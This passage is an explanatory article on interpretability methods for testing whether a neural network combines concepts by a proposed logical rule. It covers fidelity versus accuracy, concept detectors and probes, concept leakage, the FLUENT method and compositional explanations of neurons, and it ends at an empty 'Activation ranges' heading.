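# Testing whether a neural network combines concepts by a proposed logical rule

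## What it means for a network to combine concepts by a rule

Testing whether a neural network combines concepts by a proposed logical rule is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks reach their outputs. A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "kitchen". In between, it computes layers of numbers called activations. Training sets the weights that turn one layer's activations into the next, but a person can learn very little by reading those weights directly.

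One way round this is to propose a short account in ordinary terms, for example that the network returns "kitchen" when the photograph shows either a fridge or both an oven and a sink. The investigator may have guessed this account, taken it from an expert or found it with a search program, but still has to check it against the network.

### Network, concepts and rule

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) writes a network as two functions in sequence, f = g ∘ h, where h turns the input into the activations at a chosen layer and g turns those activations into the output. It defines a concept as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A logical rule needs only the values 0 and 1, and *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) restricts concepts to those two. Under this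 restriction, a concept is a property that a person can name and that an input either has or lacks, such as "contains an oven".

This definition doesn't refer to the network. A photograph contains an oven whether or not the network's activations reflect it. The truth value is supplied by a concept detector, which can be a human label, a small classifier trained on the activations (a probe), a single neuron or another model. The detector can be wrong about the photograph, so Kůr and colleagues distinguish the concept from the extractor that estimates it.

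A rule is a logical formula over concepts that predicts the network's decision. "A AND B" is true when both concepts are present, "A OR B" when at least one is, and "NOT A" when A is absent. The running example is a scene classifier, a network that sorts photographs into classes such as kitchen, bathroom and corridor, together with this rule:

*kitchen if (oven AND sink) OR fridge*

Three concepts can be present or absent in eight patterns, and the rule's truth table lists them all.

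| Oven | Sink | Fridge | Oven AND sink | Output of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | not kitchen |
| yes | no | no | no | not kitchen |
| no | yes | no | no | not kitchen |
| yes | yes | no | yes | kitchen |
| no | no | yes | no | kitchen |
| yes | no | yes | no | kitchen |
| no | yes | yes | no | kitchen |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | kitchen |

Each row is a concept combination. The fourth column is an intermediate variable, a value the rule computes on the way to its output. The rule is quite a bold proposal, because it classifies a garage with a spare fridge as a kitchen.

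The table reads "if" as "if and only if". On the weaker reading the rule would make no prediction for the top three rows, and its coverage, the share of the network's decisions about which it makes any prediction, would fall. (The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) uses the word "completeness" for the share of inputs that a rule covers. Kůr and colleagues use the same word for how well a set of concepts can reproduce the network's outputs, which is a different matter.)

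A rival rule is another formula that the same evidence might support. For example, "kitchen if oven OR fridge" differs from the kitchen rule only in the row with an oven and neither of the other two objects. A collection without such photographs cannot distinguish the two formulas.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who reports that a classifier "uses" the kitchen rule could mean any of the following, each more demanding than the last:

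- On ordinary photographs, the rule and the network give the same output.
- They still give the same output when somebody changes the concepts, say by erasing the fridge or pasting in a sink.
- The network computes the rule's intermediate variables. Somewhere in its activations it represents "oven AND sink", and its output depends on that value.

A rule that agrees with a network on ordinary photographs may disagree with it on altered ones. Suppose that in some collection fitted cupboards appear in exactly those photographs that satisfy the kitchen rule, and that the network responds only to cupboards. The rule then matches the network on every photograph. But if a photograph has a fridge and no oven, erasing the fridge and leaving the cupboards changes the rule's output to "not kitchen" while the network's output stays the same. *How do I fool you?* (2019) makes the general point that when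 features are correlated, an explanation can match a model perfectly while relying on entirely different features. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives race as an example of a variable that can matter to the explanation without mattering to the model.

Mu and Andreas produced a mismatch of this kind in a real scene classifier. One neuron that contributed to the class "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the classifier's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Because ordinary corridors contain no igloos, leaving igloos out of a rule for "clean room" would not make it less accurate on ordinary photographs, but the rule would fail on the edited one.

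A network's outputs can also match the rule on altered inputs even if the network doesn't go through the rule's steps. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a tiny network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y and then adds z. The network does store x + y in one place and z in another, but its output weights use only a third place, which stores the full sum. For the input 1, 2, 3, it stores 3, 3 and 6, and outputs the 6.

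This network gives the right total for every possible input, so its difference from the hypothesis shows only in its internal computation, and changing the digits cannot reveal it. If we replace the stored x + y with 9, its value for the input 4, 5, 6, the hypothesis predicts 9 + 3 = 12, but the network still returns 6. Replacing an internal state with its value from another input is called an interchange intervention. A probe would read x + y perfectly from this network but would not reveal that the value has no effect on the output.

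The kitchen rule has the same weakness, which here follows from logic alone. "(Oven AND sink) OR fridge" is equivalent to "(oven OR fridge) AND (sink OR fridge)" because the two formulas have the same value in all eight rows of the truth table. A network could compute "oven OR fridge" and "sink OR fridge", and return "kitchen" when both hold, without ever computing "oven AND sink". Testing the network on photographs, however they are edited, cannot show which of the two procedures it follows.

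How much of this an investigator needs depends on the purpose. Ordinary agreement between the rule and the classifier may well be enough to predict the classifier's output on similar photographs, but it is a poor basis for predictions about unusual rooms. Anyone who plans to repair the network by altering its activations has to know which intermediate values it uses.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

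Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule's output equals the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. Accuracy, measured separately for the rule and the network, is the share of inputs on which the output equals the true label. If the rule and the network both label a garage with a spare fridge "kitchen", their agreement raises the rule's fidelity, but the error lowers the accuracy of both.

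Mu and Andreas found a heuristic of this sort in a language network that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A neuron that responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". In one example, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal in a kitchen. When Mu and Andreas changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct label became "neutral", but the network answered "contradiction". "Contradiction if the second sentence contains *nobody*" is a bad rule of English, but it predicts this mistake, which a better rule of English would not.

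A rule can also match the correct labels more often than it matches the network. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees, which are rules in the form of branching questions, from networks trained on four tasks. On heart-disease data, the tree had an accuracy of 81.8% and a fidelity of 94.1%. On promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the tree was correct on 87.6% of the test examples but matched the network on only 85.7%. The network itself was correct on 90.6% and wrong on 9.4%. Because the task has two classes, these figures imply that the tree repeated the network's error on a little under 4% of all test examples and corrected it on a little under 6%. Correcting more errors than it repeated is useful in a diagnostic tool, but it is a flaw in a description of the network.

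Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argues that researchers had been pursuing two conflicting goals without noticing the conflict. When a network errs on an example, a rule either copies the error and loses accuracy or corrects it and loses fidelity to the network. Zhou recommends dropping fidelity from the evaluation when the goal is an accurate, readable classifier, and dropping accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. The second recommendation sets the right target, but a difference in accuracy is still a useful warning sign. If the rule and the network differ in accuracy by five percentage points, they must disagree on at least 5% of the inputs. Equal accuracy doesn't show that they agree, since they can err on different examples.

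### Rules of the domain and lists of important concepts

A rule supplied by an expert may also be true of the domain without being the rule the network uses. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a method by Ribeiro and Leite that uses probes to detect concepts in a network's activations, then reasons with those concepts using a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules about a domain. If the probes find "long train" and "freight train", an axiom in the knowledge base yields "long freight train". The axiom is true of trains, but the AND came from the knowledge base, and the network may have reached its own output another way, perhaps by responding to the number of wagons. The network may not even use the two concepts, because, as Lee and colleagues caution, a probe can pick up a mere correlation in the activations.

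An expert's rule is still a sensible starting hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues took one from a language data set whose labels come from an explicit logical procedure, so the procedure is guaranteed to be correct for that domain. A classifier built on the language model BERT labelled 88% of the test examples correctly. That score did not prove that the classifier followed the procedure, so they also tested its internal states and found that it implemented the procedure only partly.

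Many interpretability methods rank concepts by importance without showing how the concepts combine. For example, if ovens and sinks each appear in half of the photographs, independently of each other, then "oven AND sink" and "oven OR sink" both give each concept an importance of one half. Adding or removing the oven changes the output under AND only when there is a sink, and under OR only when there is no sink. Each case covers half of the photographs, and the same is true for the sink by symmetry. Yet the two rules give opposite outputs whenever exactly one of the objects is present.

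A different measure of importance might separate AND from OR. Suppose we start from a photograph with both objects and remove one at a time. Each removal changes the output under AND, but neither does under OR, so under OR both concepts score zero even though together they decide the answer. This measure would separate the rules by using how the output changes across combinations of concepts, which amounts to testing the rule.

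Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about internal values with a network that adds four numbers. For the input 3, 4, 5, 2, it computes 3 + 4 and 5 + 2, then adds the results. Integrated gradients, a standard method for scoring contributions to an output, assigns 7 to each of the two sums. These scores are correct but don't show which numbers went into which sum.

### Origins and order of work

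Zhou traces the extraction of rules from networks to Stephen Gallant, who wrote a routine at the end of the 1980s to explain the inferences of a simple network. The field grew quickly in the 1990s. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun tried to prove conjectured if-then rules by showing that no input that met the condition could fall into the opposite class. He also doubted that every network can be described accurately by compact rules. In 2020, Mu and Andreas used logical formulas to describe single neurons, one of which responded to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) offers an algorithm that always finds the best-matching formula, which the usual search does not guarantee, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human concept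 labels with labels from a model. Mu and Andreas warned against taking such formulas as causal proof. The interchange interventions that Geiger and colleagues built into a general method in 2021 address this gap by testing whether an internal value plays the role that a hypothesis assigns to it.

The investigator first checks that the concepts are detected reliably, because an unreliable oven detector, for example, would make every later comparison unreliable. The investigator then chooses a rule and the rival rules to compare it with, and measures how well each agrees with the network on ordinary inputs. The next step is to change the concepts to produce combinations that ordinary inputs rarely contain. If the claim covers intermediate variables inside the network, the investigator tests those too. The report should state which claim the tests support.

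## Deciding which concepts are present

To apply the kitchen rule to a photograph, the investigator must decide whether each of the rule's three concepts is present. People or vision-language models can judge this from the photograph, or the investigator can infer it from the network's activations using probes, single neurons or sparse autoencoders. Each method depends on different assumptions, and the investigator can't tell from the rule's score alone when they fail.

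### Sources of truth values

Human labels are the usual standard for judging other detectors, but they contain errors too. CUB, the standard image collection for testing concept-based models, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and a single online worker marked the attributes of each bird. Evaluations usually replace these marks with species-level labels, decided by majority vote. If the vote gives a species a red wing, every photograph of that species is labelled "red wing". *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species-level labels match the workers' marks on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, and on about 84% where the worker was most certain. Some disagreements arose because the worker was wrong, and others because the leg or wing was out of view or the bird was of a sex that lacks the marking.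 A human label is therefore evidence about a photograph only if somebody looked for the concept in that photograph.

The simplest detector inside a network is a single neuron with a threshold. The concept counts as present if the neuron's activation exceeds the threshold. Network Dissection, a method that Lee and colleagues review, finds a suitable neuron by comparing the image regions where each neuron is active with the regions that people have outlined as the concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed over the whole data set. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The method assumes that one neuron represents the concept, but later work that Lee and colleagues cite found that weighted combinations of neurons represent concepts better.

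A linear probe detects a concept, such as "oven", from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The investigator runs the network on examples with and without an oven, collects the activations z at one layer, and fits weights w and an offset β so that w · z + β is positive when there is an oven and negative otherwise. The vector w is the concept activation vector for "oven". The probe works only if a flat boundary can separate the two groups of activations and the groups differ in nothing else. If every example with an oven is a kitchen and every example without one is a bedroom, the probe may detect kitchens rather than ovens.

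A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without concept labels, that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. This fits the pattern that Kůr and colleagues call a concept autoencoder. A person names each feature afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so the name is a hypothesis that needs checking on other inputs. The reconstruction is imperfect, and Kůr and colleagues point out that the original network's output may change when it runs on the rebuilt activations.

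Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can label photographs that no person has labelled. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to get a label. One is to have the model score the similarity between the photograph and the word "oven". Another is to have it draw a box around anything it classes as an oven, with a confidence attached. The third is to prompt it with the question "Is there an oven in this image?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. All three depend on the model handling the concept well in that kind of image. Grounding DINO, a box-drawing model trained on natural images, often failed to detect the attributes of plain geometric shapes on a white background.

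### In the photograph or in the network

Suppose a photograph shows a utility room with a sink and a washing machine, and the classifier returns "kitchen" because its activations for the washing machine resemble those for an oven. A person labelling the photograph would record no oven, so it would count against the kitchen rule. A probe on the activations would probably detect an oven, and the photograph would then count in the rule's favour.

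The two detectors test different rules. One rule is "kitchen if the photograph shows an oven and a sink, or a fridge". The other replaces "the photograph shows" with "the network represents". An investigator who wants to predict the classifier's output from what is in a room needs the first rule, and so needs truth values that don't depend on the network. Any test that edits the photograph needs them too, because the edit has to change the object itself. Probes can replace human labels here only after the investigator has compared the two on similar photographs.

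A claim about the network's internal steps needs the second kind of evidence, plus proof that the network uses the concepts it represents. An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses a concept, as the digit-adding network showed. If a linear probe is inaccurate, the concept may be missing from the activations or present in a form that a linear boundary can't capture.

Probes on the last layers carry an extra risk because the activations there are close to the network's decision. An "oven" probe may respond partly to the network being about to return *kitchen*, and a rule that uses this probe would then predict the decision partly from the decision itself.

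### How detector error lowers the score of a correct rule

Suppose a network follows the kitchen rule exactly, and each of the three detectors is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. On photographs with an oven and a sink but no fridge, the oven and sink detectors both find their object in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases. In 5% of the remaining 9.75%, the fridge detector reports a fridge that isn't there, so the rule still returns "kitchen", which adds about 0.5 percentage points. The rule applied to the detectors' outputs therefore returns "kitchen" in 90.7% of cases instead of the correct 100%.

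The loss varies from one concept combination to another:

| Objects in the photograph | Network's output | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| none | not kitchen | 94.8% |
| oven only, or sink only | not kitchen | 90.5% |
| oven and sink | kitchen | 90.7% |
| fridge only | kitchen | 95.0% |
| fridge and one other | kitchen | 95.2% |
| all three | kitchen | 99.5% |

Longer conjunctions are missed more often. If five concepts are present and each detector finds its concept 95% of the time, the conjunction comes out true in only 0.95⁵ = 77% of cases. This figure assumes that the detectors fail independently. If all five failed on the same badly lit photographs, the figure would be 95%, and if no two ever failed on the same photograph, it would be 75%.

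When a concept is rare, most of a detector's positive results can be wrong even if the detector is accurate. Suppose that fridges appear in 2% of photographs and that a detector is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a fridge. It will mark "fridge" correctly on 1.9% of all photographs and mistakenly on 4.9%, so only about 28% of the photographs it marks contain a fridge. An investigator who uses this detector to collect "fridge only" photographs will mostly test the rule on photographs without fridges.

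Detector errors can even make a wrong rule score higher than the right one. Suppose the oven and fridge detectors are perfect, the sink detector is right 80% of the time, and 90% of photographs with an oven and no fridge also have a sink. On those photographs with an oven and no fridge, the correct rule agrees with the network 80% of the time. The rival rule "kitchen if oven OR fridge" doesn't use the sink detector and agrees 90% of the time. The two rules do equally well on all other photographs, so the rival scores higher overall. Anyone comparing rules should therefore measure how often each detector misses a present concept and how often it reports an absent one, then calculate the score a correct rule would get with those detectors.

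### FLUENT: weighing expert rules by measured error

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLUENT, which takes rules that experts have written for each class and uses these error rates to rank them for a given image. In the paper's bee data, for instance, bumble bees and hairy leg bees both have fuzzy bodies, but only hairy leg bees have dense hair on their hind legs. FLUENT assumes that exactly one of the supplied rules is true of each image.

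FLUENT gives each rule r the score

w(r) = P(l̂ | class of r) × Σ ∏ P(ĉᵢ | cᵢ) P(cᵢ)

where the product runs over the concepts that r mentions, and the sum runs over every combination of those concepts that makes r true.

- P(l̂ | class of r) is the probability that the classifier returns the label it did, l̂, when the true class is the one r belongs to. It comes from a table of the classifier's past errors.
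- P(ĉᵢ | cᵢ) is the probability that detector i gives the output it did, ĉᵢ, when the true value of the concept is cᵢ. It comes from the detector's errors on labelled test images.
- P(cᵢ) is how common that value of the concept is.

Dividing w(r) by the total for all the rules gives a "confidence" between 0 and 1, and FLUENT selects the rule with the highest.

In an invented example, the classifier returns "bumble bee", but the detectors find a fuzzy body and dense hind-leg hair, and neither of the two features of a green metallic sweat bee. Every detector is right 95% of the time, and every concept is present half the time. The classifier returns "bumble bee" for 90% of bumble bees and 8% of hairy leg bees. The bumble bee rule scores 0.90 × (0.95 × 0.5) × (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.011, where 0.05 is the probability of the detector error this rule requires. The hairy leg rule scores 0.08 × (0.95 ×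 0.5) × (0.95 × 0.5) = 0.018, and the green bee rule scores almost zero. FLUENT therefore selects the hairy leg rule with 63% confidence, even though the classifier returned "bumble bee".

That outcome is sensible for identifying a bee, but the selected rule cannot explain why the classifier returned "bumble bee". Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule is "not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process".

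FLUENT was tested with 12 pretrained networks, on artificial images with known concepts and on photographs of bees. On the artificial images, FLUENT found the correct rule in 96.7% of cases with the best network. The quality of the detectors made a large difference. Two versions of one network both classified more than 94% of the images correctly, but FLUENT found the correct rule in 93.7% of cases with the first, whose detectors averaged 93.3% accuracy, and in 54.0% with the second, whose detectors averaged 56.9%.

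The ResNet-50 classifier, a weak network, was correct on 39.0% of the artificial images, while the class of the selected rule was correct on 85.3%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 46.3% of the images, so the selected rules' fidelity was at most 53.7%. Even 53.7% would overstate how well the rules describe the network, because FLUENT uses the classifier's label as evidence when it picks a rule.

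On the bee photographs, the selected rule was less accurate than the classifier for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. One network's average confidence was 0.967, although only 85.8% of its selected rules were correct. The bee results are also weaker evidence than the artificial ones because all 600 evaluation photographs were in the set that supplied the classifier's error rates, and the "true" concepts came from a template for each group of bees. Nobody had checked whether the hind legs were visible in a given photograph.

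The formula can also favour shorter rules, because it uses a detector's output only for rules that mention that detector's concept. If every detector were a coin toss, this would multiply the score of a two-concept rule by 1/4 and that of a four-concept rule by 1/16, before any difference in how common their combinations are. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge this bias and give a version that uses all the detectors for every rule, but their experiments don't use it.

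### Good performance with bad detectors

A concept bottleneck model is a network that predicts concepts and then predicts the class from them. To build a post-hoc one, researchers freeze an ordinary trained network, attach concept detectors to its activations, and train a new final classifier, or head, on the detectors' scores. Good performance from the new model does not by itself show that the detectors work.

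Schmalwasser and colleagues show why this doesn't follow. They replaced the detectors with random directions in the activations, which have no meaning. As they added more directions, the model's accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones. Each random direction gives one weighted sum of the activations. If the activations vary in only m independent linear directions, m such sums are generally enough to recover them exactly, and the head can then repeat whatever the original network did.

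A second experiment used artificial images of single objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture, so the true concepts were known. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained detectors in several ways and compared a head that learned from the detectors' scores with an oracle head that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes. An investigator who tests a correct rule with imperfect detectors does the same as the oracle head.

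| Source of the detectors' training data | Detector accuracy | Learned head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| images from the task, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| visually different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
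| task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned head was almost perfect in every row because it could adapt to whatever the scores contained, which the oracle head could not do. The detectors in the second row had been 98% accurate on images like those they were trained on, so measuring accuracy on another data set would not have revealed the problem. In the last row, the correct rule scored barely above the chance level of about 3%, even though the detectors were 85% accurate. Most concepts are absent from any one object, so a detector that rarely reports its concept can be accurate on average but still fail whenever a rule requires that concept to be present.

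The third row shows that wrong training labels do little harm if the errors are random. A linear probe reaches its best fit when its remaining errors have no linear relationship with any activation. Random label errors are also unrelated to the activations, so they cancel out with enough examples. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a labelling model reports a boat wherever there is water, the probe learns to detect water.

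To measure systematic error, Schmalwasser and colleagues subtract the true label from the supplied one for each concept, then compute the absolute correlation between this error and each activation across the images. If the correlation is near zero, the errors are harmless noise, but a large correlation is a problem if the errors are also large. Errors in the labels from all three vision-language models were clearly correlated with activations, on both the artificial images and CUB.

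The measure is less convincing as a way to rank labelling models. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but its labels led to by far the worst result with the oracle head. The measure also requires true labels for at least a sample of images, and an investigator who has those can test the detectors directly.

A companion check needs no concept labels for the task. The investigator trains a classifier to tell the detectors' training images from the task images, using only the network's activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors. This distance correlated with the accuracy that detectors lost when moved between sets, at above 0.9 on the artificial images and above 0.85 on CUB.

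### Concept leakage

Random detector error usually makes a correct rule look worse than it is. A detector's score can also carry information beyond whether its concept is present. This is called concept leakage, and it can make a wrong rule look better than it is.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an extreme example of detector scores containing information beyond whether a concept is present. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained two detectors, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were therefore always false and provided no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network given only the two detectors' scores should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores were probabilities that varied with each image's distance from the detector's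 boundary, and these distances differed between odd and even digits.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues tested a logical rule in which the label was true when at least two of three independent concepts, x, y and z, were true. A model with detectors only for x and y should reach at most 75% accuracy, because x and y determine the label when they agree, which is half the time, and the model has to guess otherwise. When the researchers trained the detectors and the head together, accuracy rose above 90% because the scores for x and y had come to carry information about z. Someone who saw only the model's accuracy might well conclude that x and y suffice for the rule.

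*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this leakage between concepts from leakage about the label, which occurs when the detector's score Ĉ gives more information about the label Y than the true concept C does. The paper writes this as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both kinds of leakage for four model designs. The design with the lowest scores, close to zero, predicts the label from the image and not from the concepts, so a low leakage score does not prove that a model relies on its concepts.

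*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' marks for each photograph, and the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time. A standard bottleneck model trained on the same marks reached 58.2%. The marks are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, but the gap of about 21 points still needs an explanation.

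An investigator can check for leakage with held-out labels, which are human labels on photographs not used to train the detector. The labels must describe individual photographs, because a detector can score 100% on species-level labels by recognising the species and looking up its attributes. The standard model scored 94.8% on such labels, whereas a detector that reported only what the workers saw would have scored about 82%. For the kitchen rule, the useful test is whether the detector can distinguish kitchens with an oven from kitchens without one, because a detector that only recognises kitchens will do no better than chance.

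A random-concept control shows how much of a result is due to the number of concepts rather than their meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images, treated the side an image fell on as a "concept", and used these concepts to predict whether the digit was odd or even. With 100 random concepts, predictions from the detectors' probabilities were 92.4% accurate. If 100 named concepts had only matched that accuracy, the result would not have shown that their meanings helped.

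The usual remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1, which a logical rule requires anyway. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the label. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell to about 50%, as it should, with rounded ones. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that a model has no leakage by definition if its detectors are trained separately from the task and its scores are then rounded.

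That is too strong for testing a rule. Mahinpei and colleagues' 100 random concepts still gave 78.3% after rounding, though a single one gave only 55.8%. On CUB with species-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues could recover the species from a standard model's soft scores in 69.0% of cases and from its rounded scores in 68.5%. Rounding removes the fine gradations in a score, but a detector that has learned to recognise the species, or the kitchen, still does so when its output is 0 or 1. The rule "kitchen if oven" would then match almost any competent kitchen classifier, whether or not that classifier uses ovens.

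Saralajew and colleagues tested what concept detectors respond to by blurring the part of the bird that each concept refers to. In one widely used design, the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.017 more than when they blurred a random patch. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. They also built detectors that could see only small patches of the image, so they knew which part of the image each score came from. With species-level labels, these detectors often used the bird's head as evidence for concepts about its body, wings and tail. Labels for individual photographs reduced the problem but did not remove it.

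## Choosing the rule to test and its rivals

Once the investigator has usable detectors, they can state the rule precisely enough for a test to refute it, and list the other rules that the same results might support. "The network says kitchen when it sees an oven and a sink, or a fridge" is too vague, because someone could redefine a term to make the rule fit results that contradict it.

### What to fix before the test

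- **The target.** A classifier with 365 scene classes may return "kitchen" as its most probable class at a probability of only 40%. If the decision means "probability above one half", the same photograph is not a kitchen. A rule can also describe something inside the network, such as a neuron being active or a value that a probe reads from a layer. The neuron's threshold or the probe then belongs to the target.
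- **The concepts.** Each one needs a detector, a threshold and a policy for awkward cases, such as an oven in a poster.
- **The formula.** It must be complete, with brackets, and say whether "or" includes "both".
- **The inputs.** Almost any rule for kitchens gives the right answer on forests and beaches, so the choice of photographs can settle the score by itself.
- **The refuting result.** If imperfect detectors limit a correct rule to 90.7% agreement, as in the earlier example of an oven and a sink without a fridge, it would score below 85% on 200 such photographs less than 1% of the time, so 85% is a reasonable line.

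### Forms of rule

| Form | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | oven AND sink AND NOT bed | no alternatives, such as "or a fridge" |
| Disjunctive normal form: conjunctions joined by OR | (oven AND sink) OR fridge | covers every truth table, sometimes at great length |
| Decision list | if fridge, kitchen; otherwise if no oven, not kitchen; otherwise kitchen if sink | with one concept per question, cannot express "oven or sink but not both" |
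| At least m of n | at least two of oven, sink and fridge | gives all n concepts equal weight |
| First-order rule | some oven stands to the left of some sink | needs detectors for individual objects and their relations |
| Graded (fuzzy) rule | the larger of fridge and min(oven, sink) | depends on the functions that stand for AND and OR |

A rule stays short if it is written in a form that suits the network. "At least five of these ten concepts" takes one line, but in disjunctive normal form it needs 252 conjunctions, one for each way of choosing five concepts from ten. The kitchen rule can also be written as a counting rule, in which the fridge counts double and a kitchen needs two points.

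First-order rules can refer to individual objects. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) point out that highlighting every window cannot distinguish a tower, whose windows are above each other, from a bungalow, whose windows are side by side. In *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues explain networks that classify pictures of trains, and one of their concepts is a wagon that is both long and a passenger car. A rule with only whole-picture concepts could express that the train has a long wagon and a passenger car, but not that they are the same wagon.

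A graded rule works on detector scores between 0 and 1. If oven and sink both score 0.6, taking the smaller score for AND gives 0.6, while multiplying them gives 0.36. With a cut-off of one half, the minimum gives "kitchen" and the product doesn't. If AND is the minimum, OR the maximum and NOT one minus the score, rounding the scores before applying the rule gives the same answer as rounding the result. This min/max rule is therefore useful only when the target is graded, such as the probability of "kitchen".

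More expressive forms also make it easier to fit a rule by luck. With three concepts, there are 256 possible truth tables but only 27 conjunctions, since each concept can be required, forbidden or ignored.

### Compositional explanations of neurons

A rule may come from a guess or an expert, but a program can also search for one. Mu and Andreas search for the formula that best matches where a single neuron is active. Their main example is a scene classifier with 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. They probe it with photographs in which people have marked 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. The search has five steps:

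1. Run the network on the photographs and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the annotations, and find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at 0.5% of positions. The positions above it form the neuron's mask.
3. Take the pixels that carry each concept's label as that concept's mask, and score the concept by its overlap with the neuron's mask (shared area divided by total area).
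4. Keep the ten best formulas, join each to every concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, and score the results, about 33,000 at each step. Keep the ten best of these. This is beam search, and the ten survivors are the beam.
5. Repeat up to a maximum length and return the formula with the highest score.

The logic works pixel by pixel, so AND requires both labels to apply to the same pixel. Hardly any pixel belongs to both an oven and a sink, so "oven AND sink" is false almost everywhere, even in a photograph that shows both. AND is useful for labels that can share a pixel, as in "living room AND (sofa OR cushion)". To search for the kitchen rule, the investigator would need concepts that are true or false of a whole photograph. Mu and Andreas did the equivalent for their language network, using concepts that describe a whole pair of sentences.

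For the scene classifier's unit 483, "water" scores 0.14 and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scores 0.16. The connection with water is far too strong to be chance, since two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025 on average. But the longer formula improves the score only slightly. If each formula's mask is as large as the neuron's, "water" covers about 25% of the neuron's active pixels and the longer formula about 28%. The neuron and the longer formula still disagree on 84% of the pixels that either covers.

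The search could also have found an improvement of this size by chance. Three concepts and three connectives give about 12 billion formulas, counting different orderings separately, and the best of them will usually beat the best single concept even if the extra terms only fit accidental features of these photographs. Across all neurons, the average best score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Before relying on the 0.02 gain, an investigator should check that it also appears on new photographs. Repeating the search after shuffling the neuron's masks among the photographs would show how much a formula gains from length alone.

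Mu and Andreas produced better evidence for "NOT blue" by editing an image. A neuron for non-blue water contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", and when they made the water blue, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". The edit doesn't support "OR river", which may have entered the formula only because annotators called some water "river".

A longer formula is more informative when it changes the explanation of what a neuron detects. Unit 106 scored 0.05 when described as a bullring detector, 0.12 with a formula of three concepts, and 0.17 with a formula of ten, most of them sports fields and courts. For another neuron, the best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded that this neuron detects vertical rails, for which the data set had no label. The formula lists things that have rails, so it would fail on a railing that belonged to none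 of them.

They also report that 97% of the three-concept formulas describe only one neuron, compared with 42% of the single concepts, and take this as a sign of specialised neurons. Some of that increase would occur without specialisation, because 512 neurons are far less likely to share a formula when there are billions of possible formulas.

### Activation ranges

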